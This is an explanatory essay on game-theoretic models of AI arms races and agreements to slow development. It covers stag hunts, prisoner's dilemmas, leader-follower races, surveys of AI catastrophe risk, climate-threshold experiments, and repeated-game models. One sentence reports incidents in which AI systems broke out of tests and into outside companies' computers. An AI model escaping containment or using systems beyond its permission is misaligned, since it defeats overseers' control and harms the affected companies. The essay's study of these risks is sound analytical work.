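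Under this formula, governments could also lower the threshold without anyone becoming more afraid. If B rose to 60, perhaps because the winner had promised to share its technology, the threshold would fall from 24 to 12. If accelerating raised a country's chance of finishing first from 50% to only 60%, the threshold would be 8.

### A leader and a follower

In both of these models, the rivals are equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also covers races in which one side is ahead. Each state either races or pauses. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it does. Pausing means taking every precaution, so if both states pause, one of them still wins, but safely.

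A safe win scores 1, and C is the harm from catastrophe on the same scale. If C is 2, catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. Technological uncertainty, σ (sigma), measures how unpredictable the race is. When σ is low, a small lead or slightly more speed nearly decides the result.

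Each state has two thresholds, one for each thing its rival might do. Let a be the winner's advantage, p the 15% risk, and w the state's chance of winning when both states do the same thing. The state prefers to pause when C is above:

- (a/p)(1 − e^(−p/σ))(1 − w) − 1, if the rival pauses
- (a(1 − p)/p)(e^(p/σ) − 1)(1 − w) − 1, if the rival races

For equal rivals, w is 0.5. With a at 1 and σ at 0.1, the first threshold is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.59, and the second is 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1 = 8.86. If catastrophe is less than 1.59 times as bad as winning is good, both states race. Between 1.59 and 8.86 they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.86 each pauses whatever the other does.

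The stag hunt ends at 8.86 because a state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18% chance of finishing first, in which case no catastrophe occurs. Pausing alone therefore cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 12.3%. If a catastrophe would be bad enough, even this small reduction is worth a much lower chance of winning.

A lead changes the results a good deal. Roussel and colleagues measure it on an abstract scale, where a lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 73% chance of winning if both states do the same thing, and a lead of 0.2 gives it 88%. The table shows the range of C for each result.

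| Lead | Both race | Stag hunt | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | never | above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | never | above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | below 1.35 | never | 1.35 to 3.56 | above 3.56 |

With a lead of 0.2, the leader can pause against a racing follower and still have a 62% chance of finishing first, so a small fear of catastrophe is enough to make it slow down. The follower has a 12% chance of winning if both pause and a 38% chance if it alone races, so it will pause only if catastrophe is more than 3.56 times as bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues call this region "subversion". It rules out a stag hunt once the lead passes about 0.13, where the leader would win 79% of the time.

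A lead can remove the need for trust. With a lead of 0.2 and a cost above 1.35, the leader pauses whatever it expects the follower to do, so the outcome depends only on whether the follower fears catastrophe enough to pause too.

Other assumptions change these numbers. For equal rivals, if the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the game is a stag hunt from 0.81 to 5.91. If σ doubles to 0.2, the range is 0.76 to 2.16, because extra speed is then less likely to decide the race. If racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15%, the range is 2.93 to 5.16. The threshold does not triple when the risk falls to a third, because Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that cuts fewer corners also gains less speed.

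They also assume, optimistically, that a pause removes all of the risk. If a careful winner still had a 5% chance of losing control, and racing gave the same gain in speed, the cost would have to be about 2.7, rather than 1.59, for mutual restraint between equal rivals to be stable.

### Whether a close race favours a truce

Roussel and colleagues conclude that racing dominates when the rivals are nearly level, because the temptation to speed up by cutting corners is strongest then. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, argue that near parity favors cooperation instead. They wrote after DeepSeek released a model that matched some recent American ones, which many Americans took as a reason to race harder.

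Goldstein and Salib compare the arms race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the other starts ten miles away, should run. If both are at the starting line and can agree to cancel the race, they should. Goldstein and Salib think two countries at rough parity are in the second position, since each has to take seriously the possibility of being dominated for good. A truce looks better the more a country dislikes risk.

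On this argument, both runners would want a truce, but each would gain by breaking it. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and being shot is worth −500. Running an even race is then worth −200 on average, so cancelling is much better. But a runner who carries on after the other has stopped gets the 100 for certain. The payoff from cancelling together (R) is higher than the payoff from racing (P), but the payoff from cheating (T) is higher still, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Cheating becomes unattractive only if reaching the finishing line is also dangerous. Goldstein and Salib recognise that each country would worry about the other racing in secret, and they propose a jointly run frontier laboratory, with mutual transparency about the best models.

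Once the danger is added, the thresholds of Roussel and colleagues partly support them. Equal rivals can keep a mutual pause when catastrophe costs as little as 1.59, compared with 2.79 and 3.56 for the other leads in the table. But if equal rivals don't trust each other, they can get stuck in mutual racing at costs as high as 8.86, whereas a clear leader would pause at a much lower cost. The range of costs in which racing is the only equilibrium is widest at a modest lead of about 0.13, where it reaches 3.1. At that lead, the follower is far enough behind to gamble, and the leader is not far enough ahead to let it.

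Goldstein and Salib also argue from "momentum": if AI systems speed up economic growth or further AI research, each step ahead may be worth more than the one before. Rivals who are level would then gain the least from extra effort, particularly as the other side can match it. Roussel and colleagues make the opposite assumption. In their model only finishing first counts, so speed is most valuable in a tie. Racing alone raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to 82% if the two are level, but only from 88% to 97% if it is already 0.2 ahead. Which assumption is more realistic depends on whether the prize goes to whoever reaches some threshold first or grows with the size of the lead. Katzke and Futerman's decisive advantage, which arrives in a sudden leap, is closer to a threshold.

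### What people say the risk is

The best-known survey of AI researchers, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected predictions from 2,778 of them in October 2023. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). That paper also surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard University, whose mean answer to a similar question before the event was 50.5%. The gap probably reflects who chose to attend, although the wording differed slightly and AI advanced a lot in the two years between the surveys.

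More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveyed AI experts in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. If AI progress is slow, the median estimate is 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, the median is 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. These forecasts are close to the estimates needed for the models, because they compare two speeds of development. But they cover every way in which AI might kill that many people, including wars and deliberate attacks, and rapid progress is not quite the same as racing.

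Company leaders tend to give higher estimates. Elon Musk, who heads xAI, has put the risk at around 20%, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at between 10% and 25% (Scribner, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Amodei's estimate was for the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" (quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026).

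Other specialists' estimates fall far outside this range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of over 4,000 researchers and answers its title question with "our survey suggests not". In August 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, put the risk at 10% to 20% and said anybody who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

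Forecasters who start from a specific scenario of very fast progress get much higher figures. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the example, if development runs at full speed, AI goes from automating programming to outclassing top human experts in 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The chance would be 40% if developers first had to make a convincing case that each system was safe.

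The table converts some of these estimates into the ratio that the LessWrong formula requires. The ratio is how large the harm of a catastrophe would have to be, as a multiple of the benefit of winning, for someone with that estimate to keep an agreement not to build.

| Estimate | Feared risk | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, slow progress, by 2100 | 2% | 49 |
| Grace and colleagues, median | 5% | 19 |
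| Expert panel, rapid progress, by 2100 | 10% | 9 |
| Grace and colleagues, mean | 16.2% | 5.2 |
| Musk | 20% | 4 |
| Amodei | 10% to 25% | 9 to 3 |
| AI Futures Project, full speed | 75% | 0.33 |

Most of these ratios are modest if catastrophe means extinction. A government that accepted the median researcher's 5% would hold back if its rival did too, provided it thought extinction was 20 times as bad as winning was good. But few respondents were estimating the risk of a race. Someone who gives 5% overall may be allowing for the chance that nobody builds advanced AI, or that developers take their time, and would then give a higher figure for a race.

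An agreement may also leave some danger behind, and the ratio needed then depends mainly on how much risk racing adds. If the expert panel's 10% is the risk of a race and its 2% is the risk that remains under restraint, the ratio rises from 9 to 11.25. With the AI Futures Project's 75% and 40%, it is about 0.7, even if restraint brings no share of the prize.

The extra danger can also depend heavily on who holds back. In its main scenario, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% if everyone races, 29% if only the leader pauses to work on safety, and 6.7% after two years of mutual restraint. On these figures, the leader can remove most of the danger alone, but only for as long as it stays ahead, which is at most 12 months. When the modellers assume the fast phase of AI progress lasts 36 months instead of 18, the three figures become 87%, 49% and 26.1%. These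 results mainly show what follows from the forecasters' starting judgments.

Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% figure themselves, based on surveys including that of Grace and colleagues. They set it above the median of about 5% for extinction because respondents gave higher odds to a broader set of disasters. At 15%, the required ratio is only 1.59 for equal rivals in their model, compared with 5.7 under the LessWrong formula. A moderate estimate of the risk can therefore support mutual restraint in either model. Under the LessWrong formula, however, someone who thinks the risk is 1% or less would have to consider catastrophe at least 99 times as bad as winning is good.

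### People who want to win more than they fear catastrophe

The people in charge may not weigh catastrophe against winning in such ratios. One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that the benefit of winning could outweigh the harm of catastrophe. Catastrophe would kill everyone now alive, but the winner might shape the whole future according to their own values. Winning might also bring a cure for ageing, which gives a leader who expects to die without one a personal reason to hurry. The post's writer replied that few government decision-makers think about life extension, though the heads of AI companies may well do so.

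For such a person the threshold can be very high. If winning is worth 1,000 and catastrophe −100, it is 91%. But that figure assumes that restraint means giving up the prize for ever. Suppose instead that both sides pause, and that the pause preserves some fraction k of the value of winning. R is then kW, and the threshold becomes:

(1 − k)W / (W + |D|)

However little a person minds catastrophe, the risk threshold is always below 1 − k, where k is the share of the prize that a pause preserves. If a pause preserves 80% of the prize, anyone whose feared risk is above 20% should prefer to pause, because losing control would destroy the prize too. In the example, the threshold falls from 91% to 18%.

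The objection is strongest for people who cannot wait or will not share. An elderly leader who wants to live for centuries may think a ten-year pause preserves almost nothing. A government that wants supremacy cannot split it with its rival. If a pause gives each side an even chance of winning later, and losing is worth 0, then k is 0.5 and the threshold in the example is 45%, or higher if losing is worse than that. But someone who mainly wants AI's medical and economic benefits could get most of them from a slower programme, whichever country ran it.

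Public statements seldom show which of these people a leader is. In September 2026 President Donald Trump explained his opposition to a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). A president might say this because he valued victory above everything, because he thought the risk was tiny, or only because he assumed that China would race regardless. In the LessWrong model, only the last of these presidents would hold back if China did.

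The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, published in September 2026, reports a survey that asked American national security professionals about the trade-off more directly. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people, and gave the highest chance they would accept in order to keep pursuing American leadership in AI. For 61% of them, the estimate was at or above that limit. The sample was small, just over 100 people, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, supported the work. The survey closed before that summer's incidents in which AI systems broke out of tests and into outside companies' computers.

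Many of these limits must have been low. Only 40% of respondents thought such a catastrophe had at least a 5% chance of happening by 2050. If everyone answered both questions about the same period, at least 21% of respondents put the risk below 5% and still considered it at or above the most they could accept. In the LessWrong formula, a limit below 5% means treating catastrophe as more than 19 times as bad as winning is good. These respondents were judging the deaths of 10 million people, not extinction.

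However, the question did not specify what China would be doing. A respondent who found the risk unacceptable might have imagined both countries slowing down, or the United States slowing down alone. The answer shows a preference for R over T only if the respondent imagined both slowing down. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the survey, complains in its foreword that this community has reached the right verdict but has not got its institutions to act on it. The same gap between officials' beliefs and their government's actions would appear in a stag hunt if the officials expected their rival to race.

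## When nobody knows where the danger begins

In the models so far, each rival chooses between restraint and racing, but in practice restraint comes in degrees. A developer that has agreed to hold back can still train a system slightly more capable than its last one, and then another, and at some point people may lose control. A government can therefore be unsure whether a catastrophe would happen, how bad it would be, and at what level of capability the danger begins.

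Uncertainty about whether a catastrophe would happen and how bad it would be is easy to include in the earlier calculations. Someone who weighs outcomes by their probability treats a 50% chance of losing 1,800 the same as a certain loss of 900, and the risk thresholds already use averages of this kind. Uncertainty about where the danger begins can do more damage, because it can turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. This theory comes from the study of climate treaties.

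### A known edge and a hidden one

In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the economist Scott Barrett (2013) modelled countries deciding how far to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. Every cut brings a small benefit to all of them. If the cuts reach a certain total (the danger point), they also avert a catastrophe.

In one of Barrett's examples, 20 countries must together cut 600 units, or 30 each, to avoid catastrophe. Each country gains 1 from every unit that any country cuts, and cutting q units costs it q²/2. If all the others cut 30, a country that cheats will cut only 1 unit, because any further cut would cost it more than the ordinary benefit it gets in return. It saves 449.5 in costs and gives up 29 of that benefit, so it gains 420.5, but it also brings on the catastrophe. If each country would lose more than 420.5 in the catastrophe, each will do its share as long as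 the others do theirs. In Barrett's words, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". Failure is also stable, because no country can profitably reach 600 alone.

Fear of catastrophe doesn't always work this well, even when the danger point is known. All 20 countries would be better off avoiding a catastrophe if each stood to lose more than 50 from it. But if each stands to lose between 50 and 420.5, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

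Now suppose they know only that the danger point lies somewhere between 590 and 610, with every value equally likely. To be safe, each must cut 30.5 units. A country that cuts slightly less no longer causes a certain catastrophe. Each unit it holds back saves it about 30 and raises the risk by 5 percentage points, so it will cheat unless the catastrophe would cost it about 590. If the range is 500 to 700, each unit changes the risk by only half a point, and the cost has to be about 6,800. (Barrett's own table gives 8,703 and 11,560, but these figures don't seem to follow from his formula for a country's best choice.)

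A wider range of possible danger points makes each small act of cheating less likely to trigger the catastrophe, although the catastrophe would be just as bad. Barrett concludes that a hidden danger point will usually turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. He allows for exceptions when the harm is huge, the range is narrow and the countries are few.

### What groups do in the laboratory

In an experiment published in 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues put people in groups of six and gave each player €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, without talking to the others. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If the fund fell short, they lost all their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*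 recounts that most groups missed the target. Even when the risk was 90%, only five of the ten groups reached it.

A player who pays a fair share of €20 in a successful group keeps €20. A player who pays nothing in a group that fails keeps an average of €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. Only the 90% version therefore gives players a clear reason to reach the target, so its failures are the ones that need explaining. Barrett argues that those groups failed because the players weren't allowed to talk. He calculates that if they could sign a treaty, nobody would gain by leaving it. The other five would cut their payments to €84 in total, and the player who left could either pay the missing €36 or face the 90% risk. Either way, that player could expect to end up with €4 instead of €20.

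In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let players communicate and hid the danger point from some of them. They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and put them in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, and everyone lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

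In some groups, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In others, the danger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. When the danger point is uncertain, a player who keeps a €1 chip instead of contributing it gives up €0.05 and adds 1 percentage point to the risk of losing €15, which is an expected loss of another €0.15. The player clearly does better by keeping the €1 and losing €0.20. But contributing the chip would be worth €2 to the ten players together, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

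When the danger point and the loss were both known, eight of the ten groups avoided catastrophe. In each of the other two, a single player had badly broken a pledge. When only the size of the loss was uncertain, all ten groups succeeded. When the danger point was hidden, nine of the ten groups were certain to fail and the tenth had a 93% chance of failing. Groups with a hidden danger point proposed an average of 166 chips, pledged about 158 and bought 77.

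In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) asked how narrow the range must be. In theory, players should cooperate if it is no wider than the loss divided by what a player saves by skipping a chip. Here that is 15/0.95, or 15.8 chips. With a range of ten chips (145 to 155), four of ten groups made themselves completely safe and the rest had at least a 30% chance of escaping. With a range of 20 chips (140 to 160), every group failed. The share of players who kept their pledges fell from 98% with a known danger point to 80% and then 55% in these two versions, and to 18% with a range of 100 chips. (The results for the known point and the widest range match those of 2012 exactly, so they are probably from the same groups.)

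Other researchers have mostly found a weaker effect. *On the provision of public goods with probabilistic and ambiguous thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2015) and *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reused Milinski's ten-round game but let players make proposals and pledges. Almost every group that knew the danger point succeeded, which supports Barrett's explanation of the earlier failures. When the point was hidden, the average chance of success was about 42%.

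*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone and colleagues, reports a later experiment with 750 people in which the effect also depended on how much players had to give up. The effect was small when safety cost about half of their money and large when it cost three-quarters.

Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, failed to reproduce the effect in a game very similar to Barrett and Dannenberg's. They note that their players mostly kept their pledges. They also left out the practice rounds, in which Barrett and Dannenberg's players could have learned how others behaved, but they aren't sure that this explains the difference.

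The table gives the average chance of avoiding catastrophe, except for the 750-person experiment, where it gives the share of groups that reached the middle of the range.

| Experiment | Known danger point | Hidden danger point |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012 | 80% | under 1% |
| Dannenberg and colleagues | 100% | about 42% |
| Hurlstone and colleagues, 2025 | 90% | 42% |
| Hurlstone and colleagues, 750 people, easier target | 100% | 80% |
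| Hurlstone and colleagues, 750 people, harder target | 64% | 28% |
| Carlsson and colleagues | 60% | 50% |

Most of this evidence supports Barrett on the direction of the effect, but not the near-total collapse seen in 2012. Mantilla's review of experiments on shared resources, *Environmental uncertainty in commons dilemmas*, likewise found that uncertainty about the environment made most groups do worse.

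### Small steps toward an unknown point

Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be for people to lose control of it, but both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) know the safety threshold. The technological uncertainty in Roussel and colleagues' model is about who will win the race, not where the danger begins.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) comes closer to addressing the problem. It points out that people may not recognise a dangerous capability until somebody has built it. It also considers rivals who choose how much computing power to use, rather than just whether to race. As long as competitors are advancing, using a little more may always bring an advantage, in which case slowing down is not stable.

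Uncertainty about where the danger begins can undo a stag hunt. Suppose two rivals could each advance by up to 300 small steps in capability. Catastrophe begins at one of these steps, each equally likely, and each side would lose 900 if it happened. A one-step lead is worth 5 to the side that has it and sets the other back by 5. If the only choice were between taking no steps and taking all 300, both would stop, because taking all 300 makes catastrophe certain. But a single step adds only a third of a percentage point to the risk, an expected loss of 3 for each side. A side that takes that step alone also gains 5 from its lead, so it comes out ahead by 2.

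The table shows the payoffs for one step, with T, R, P and S as before, and compares them with the payoffs for a narrower range of 100 steps, where each step carries a loss of 9.

| Width of the range | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 steps | 2 | 0 | −3 | −8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 100 steps | −4 | 0 | −9 | −14 | Stag hunt |

The game changes when 180 steps remain in the range, which is the harm from catastrophe divided by the value of a one-step lead. If the range is 300 steps, the rivals will keep taking steps until about 180 remain. By then they will have run a 40% risk of catastrophe, and neither will have a lead. They stop there only because they know where the range ends. If they took each safe step as a sign that the danger was further off than they had thought, they might never stop.

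How well this describes AI depends on what a small lead is worth and how great the harm would be. Katzke and Futerman expect the decisive advantage to come in a sudden leap, in which case a small step short of it would gain little. If the harm from extinction is 9,000 instead of 900, the game remains a stag hunt up to a range of 1,800 steps. Barrett's exceptions also fit AI better than they fit the climate, since there are only two leading countries and the harm could be enormous. Each of two countries bears half the total harm that its own cheating risks, compared with a twentieth if there are 20.

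AI also differs from the climate in how the danger builds up. Emissions add together, so one country's cuts can make up for another's excess, but a single AI developer that goes too far could ruin everybody. Carlsson and colleagues tested something similar in a second version of their game, where the group was safe only if its lowest contributor reached the danger point. Hiding the danger point should do less harm in this version, because each player's choice matters more. If the danger point is anywhere from 10 to 20 tokens per player, the risk rises by about 9 percentage points when the lowest contributor gives one token less. That costs the player about €1.40 on average and saves only €0.50. Any contribution from 10 to 20 tokens is therefore stable if everyone gives the same amount.

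Yet the average chance of success fell from 90% with a known danger point to 15% with a hidden one. A few players were responsible for the drop: only 17% gave fewer than 15 tokens. But if players chose independently, a group of ten had a 16% chance of containing no such players, compared with 69% for a pair. Two governments might therefore do much better than these groups, if no other state or company could build the same systems.

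AI is also harder than these games because their players at least knew the range in which the danger point could lie and the odds within it. In the experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues, groups that did not know the odds did especially badly. However, *Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management* reports that groups told only that a danger point existed cooperated about as well as groups given a range. A rough estimate of where AI becomes dangerous might therefore help very little.

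### Warnings on the way

Tests and near misses might show developers roughly where the danger lies before they reach it. Hurlstone and colleagues tested such warnings in a 2025 experiment. Players were first told that the danger point lay somewhere between $0 and $240, and halfway through, some of them learned that the range was narrower. Narrowing it to $84–$156 made no difference. Narrowing it to $108–$132 raised the average chance of success from 42% to 61%, though with only ten groups in each version, this could have been luck. About $2 more from each player would have made the typical group in this last version completely safe, but only two of the ten groups paid enough to be completely safe.

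People may also learn that the danger is closer than anyone thought. In the 750-person experiment, Hurlstone and colleagues told some groups halfway through that they would probably need to contribute 150 tokens to be safe, instead of 100. These groups gave much more in the second half, but only 28% to 36% of them reached 150, compared with 28% of groups that had faced an uncertain target of about 150 from the start.

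An AI warning would therefore have to be both precise and early. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that climate warnings can be both, because the signs appear only near the tipping point, when there is little time to act. AI developers have an advantage because they can stop training more capable systems much faster than a country can replace its power stations. But if an incident frightens everybody without showing how much further developers can safely go, they will still be tempted to train a more capable system.

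### Drawing a line by agreement

If there is no clear natural danger point, governments could choose a limit themselves. They might agree on a maximum amount of computing power for training a model, or ban systems that can do certain things in tests. Both sides would then know what counted as a breach, even if they disagreed about where the real danger began.

In 2009, climate negotiators in Copenhagen agreed to keep warming below 2°C, but Barrett and Dannenberg judged that the cuts countries then pledged virtually guaranteed that they would miss the target. In a 2025 laboratory experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues, each group's agreed target was the average of its players' proposals. When the danger point was hidden, these players also pledged less than their target required, and then paid less than they had pledged.

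An agreed line does not change what happens to a side that crosses it. In the example with 300 steps, suppose the rivals agree to stop at the edge. A side that takes the first step past it still gains 5 and loses 3, as it did before the agreement.

The line is more useful if the game is already a stag hunt. With a range of 100 steps, neither side wants to go further than the other, but they could stop together at the edge, ten steps in or fifty. With an agreed limit, both know where to stop. Talking also helped the players in the experiment by Carlsson and colleagues. In the version where the lowest contributor decided the outcome, proposals and pledges raised the chance of success from 30% to 90% with a known danger point, but only from 2% to 15% with a hidden one.

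In a prisoner's dilemma, the line deters cheating only if there is a penalty for crossing it. Barrett jokes that countries could build a "Doomsday Machine" to set off a catastrophe once emissions passed a chosen level. His serious example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that don't join. The loss of trade outweighs the gain from free riding, so each country wants to join if the others do.

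The penalty needed to deter a side from breaking an AI limit could be much smaller than the loss from a catastrophe. In the 300-step example, a side that cheats alone does best to take 60 steps. It then has an 80% chance of a lead worth 300 and a 20% chance of losing 900, so cheating is worth 60 on average. A penalty of more than 60 would deter it if the penalty were certain to be imposed. If there were no danger, a lead of 300 steps would be worth 1,500, and the penalty would have to exceed 1,500. Fear of catastrophe can therefore greatly reduce the penalty needed to enforce an agreement, even when that fear is too weak to hold the agreement together by itself.

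## Races in which rivals can watch and respond

One party to an agreement can punish the other for breaking it. A government that sees its rival racing can start racing too, and a rival that expects this may decide not to start. Most of the models so far don't allow this response, because each side chooses only once. When rivals can watch each other and change course, they can sometimes keep an agreement even when the risk of catastrophe is much lower.

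### Teams that cut corners

Much of the formal work on AI races builds on a model in which teams cannot respond to one another. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

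Suppose every team can see the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by 0.3. To overtake, the next team must set its safety level at least 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader's safety level is s and the enmity between teams is e, overtaking is worth at most s − 0.3 to the next team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The next team gives up as long as s is no higher than 0.3/e, so the leader chooses that level. With enmity at its maximum of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

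The table gives the average chance of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity and more rivals generally make the race more dangerous. So does more information, because two teams that discover they are almost level cut safety to almost nothing. But Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can make the race slightly safer if teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than cutting corners (high μ). Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely wins against a large field. Open information can also be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low.

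In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck and find that open information is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Otherwise open information makes the race safer, because rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less. They quote Albert Einstein, who later said he would have "done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

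All of this information is about how capable the rivals are. A team that knows what its rivals are doing, by contrast, can hold back on condition that they hold back too.

### Agreements that last many rounds

In the one-shot RAND model, countries keep an agreement to go slowly only if the shared harm from acceleration, c, is above a threshold, which was 24 in the earlier example. In the repeated version by Abraham and colleagues, countries choose again each round, and AGI can arrive in any round and end the game. The countries can agree to go slowly until any of them breaks the agreement, then accelerate permanently, a strategy called a grim trigger.

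Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and ignore anything the countries earn before then. A country that cheats gets its head start only if AGI arrives in that same round, so an advantage worth 24 is worth 2.4 on average. After that, both countries accelerate and the shared cost is certain. By the paper's formula, the agreement holds if c is above 2.4, a tenth of the one-shot threshold. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, c must be above 12.

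Before AGI arrives, countries also earn something from less advanced AI. Suppose each earns 5 a round if both go slowly, 4 if both accelerate, because racing is expensive and neither gains on the other, and 7 if it accelerates alone. With a 10% chance of AGI per round, they can expect nine rounds of earnings. A country that cheats gets 7 once and then 4 a round, which is worse than a steady 5, and the agreement would hold even if acceleration were perfectly safe. With a 50% chance per round, they can expect only one round of earnings, and c must be above 12.5. If the countries could not react to each other, the earnings would help sustain the agreement only if going slowly together paid each country more than accelerating alone.

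In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in a simulated population whose members copy whichever strategies do well. Unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. When the final prize is much larger than the earnings from each step, unsafe development spreads unless the risk of a setback is above 78%, although everyone would do better with safe development once the risk is above 33%. In a race long enough for the earnings from each step to outweigh the prize, safe developers take over, along with those who start safely and then copy their rival's last move. The setback in the main model hits only the unsafe developer, but Han and colleagues report that sharing it among the racers doesn't change the results.

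These agreements all weaken as the finish approaches, because there is less future left in which to punish a cheat.

### Keeping pace with safety

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models a race with no finish line. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and each sees the other's progress immediately. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety, meaning the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

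A disaster can occur only while the more capable firm is above the safety level. It can then strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The rate at which disasters strike, called the hazard, can grow with the distance above the safety level. During a pause, the danger continues until the safety level catches up with the existing system's capability.

Before any disaster, a firm's profit is:

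profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. α (alpha) is how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β (beta) is how much it loses from its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms' profits grow if they advance together.

In this model, firms show restraint by pacing, with both advancing at speed g, as fast as safety does. Their profits then grow at rate g(α − β), without danger. If both race, their profits grow at rate α − β, but they face the hazard. Because the hazard may rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make a race starting from the safety level worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard.

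Their main theorem concerns strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium, but racing by both firms in every situation no longer is.

The lower cutoff is the extra growth the firms get from racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is smaller than this, both prefer to race, and neither can stop the other from racing. The upper cutoff comes from the case of a leader exactly level with safety. Because it is ahead, it alone decides whether any firm crosses into danger. If it slows from full speed to g, it gives up (1 − g)α in growth and avoids the hazard. If the hazard is larger than (1 − g)α, the leader will slow down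 for a while even if its rival never does.

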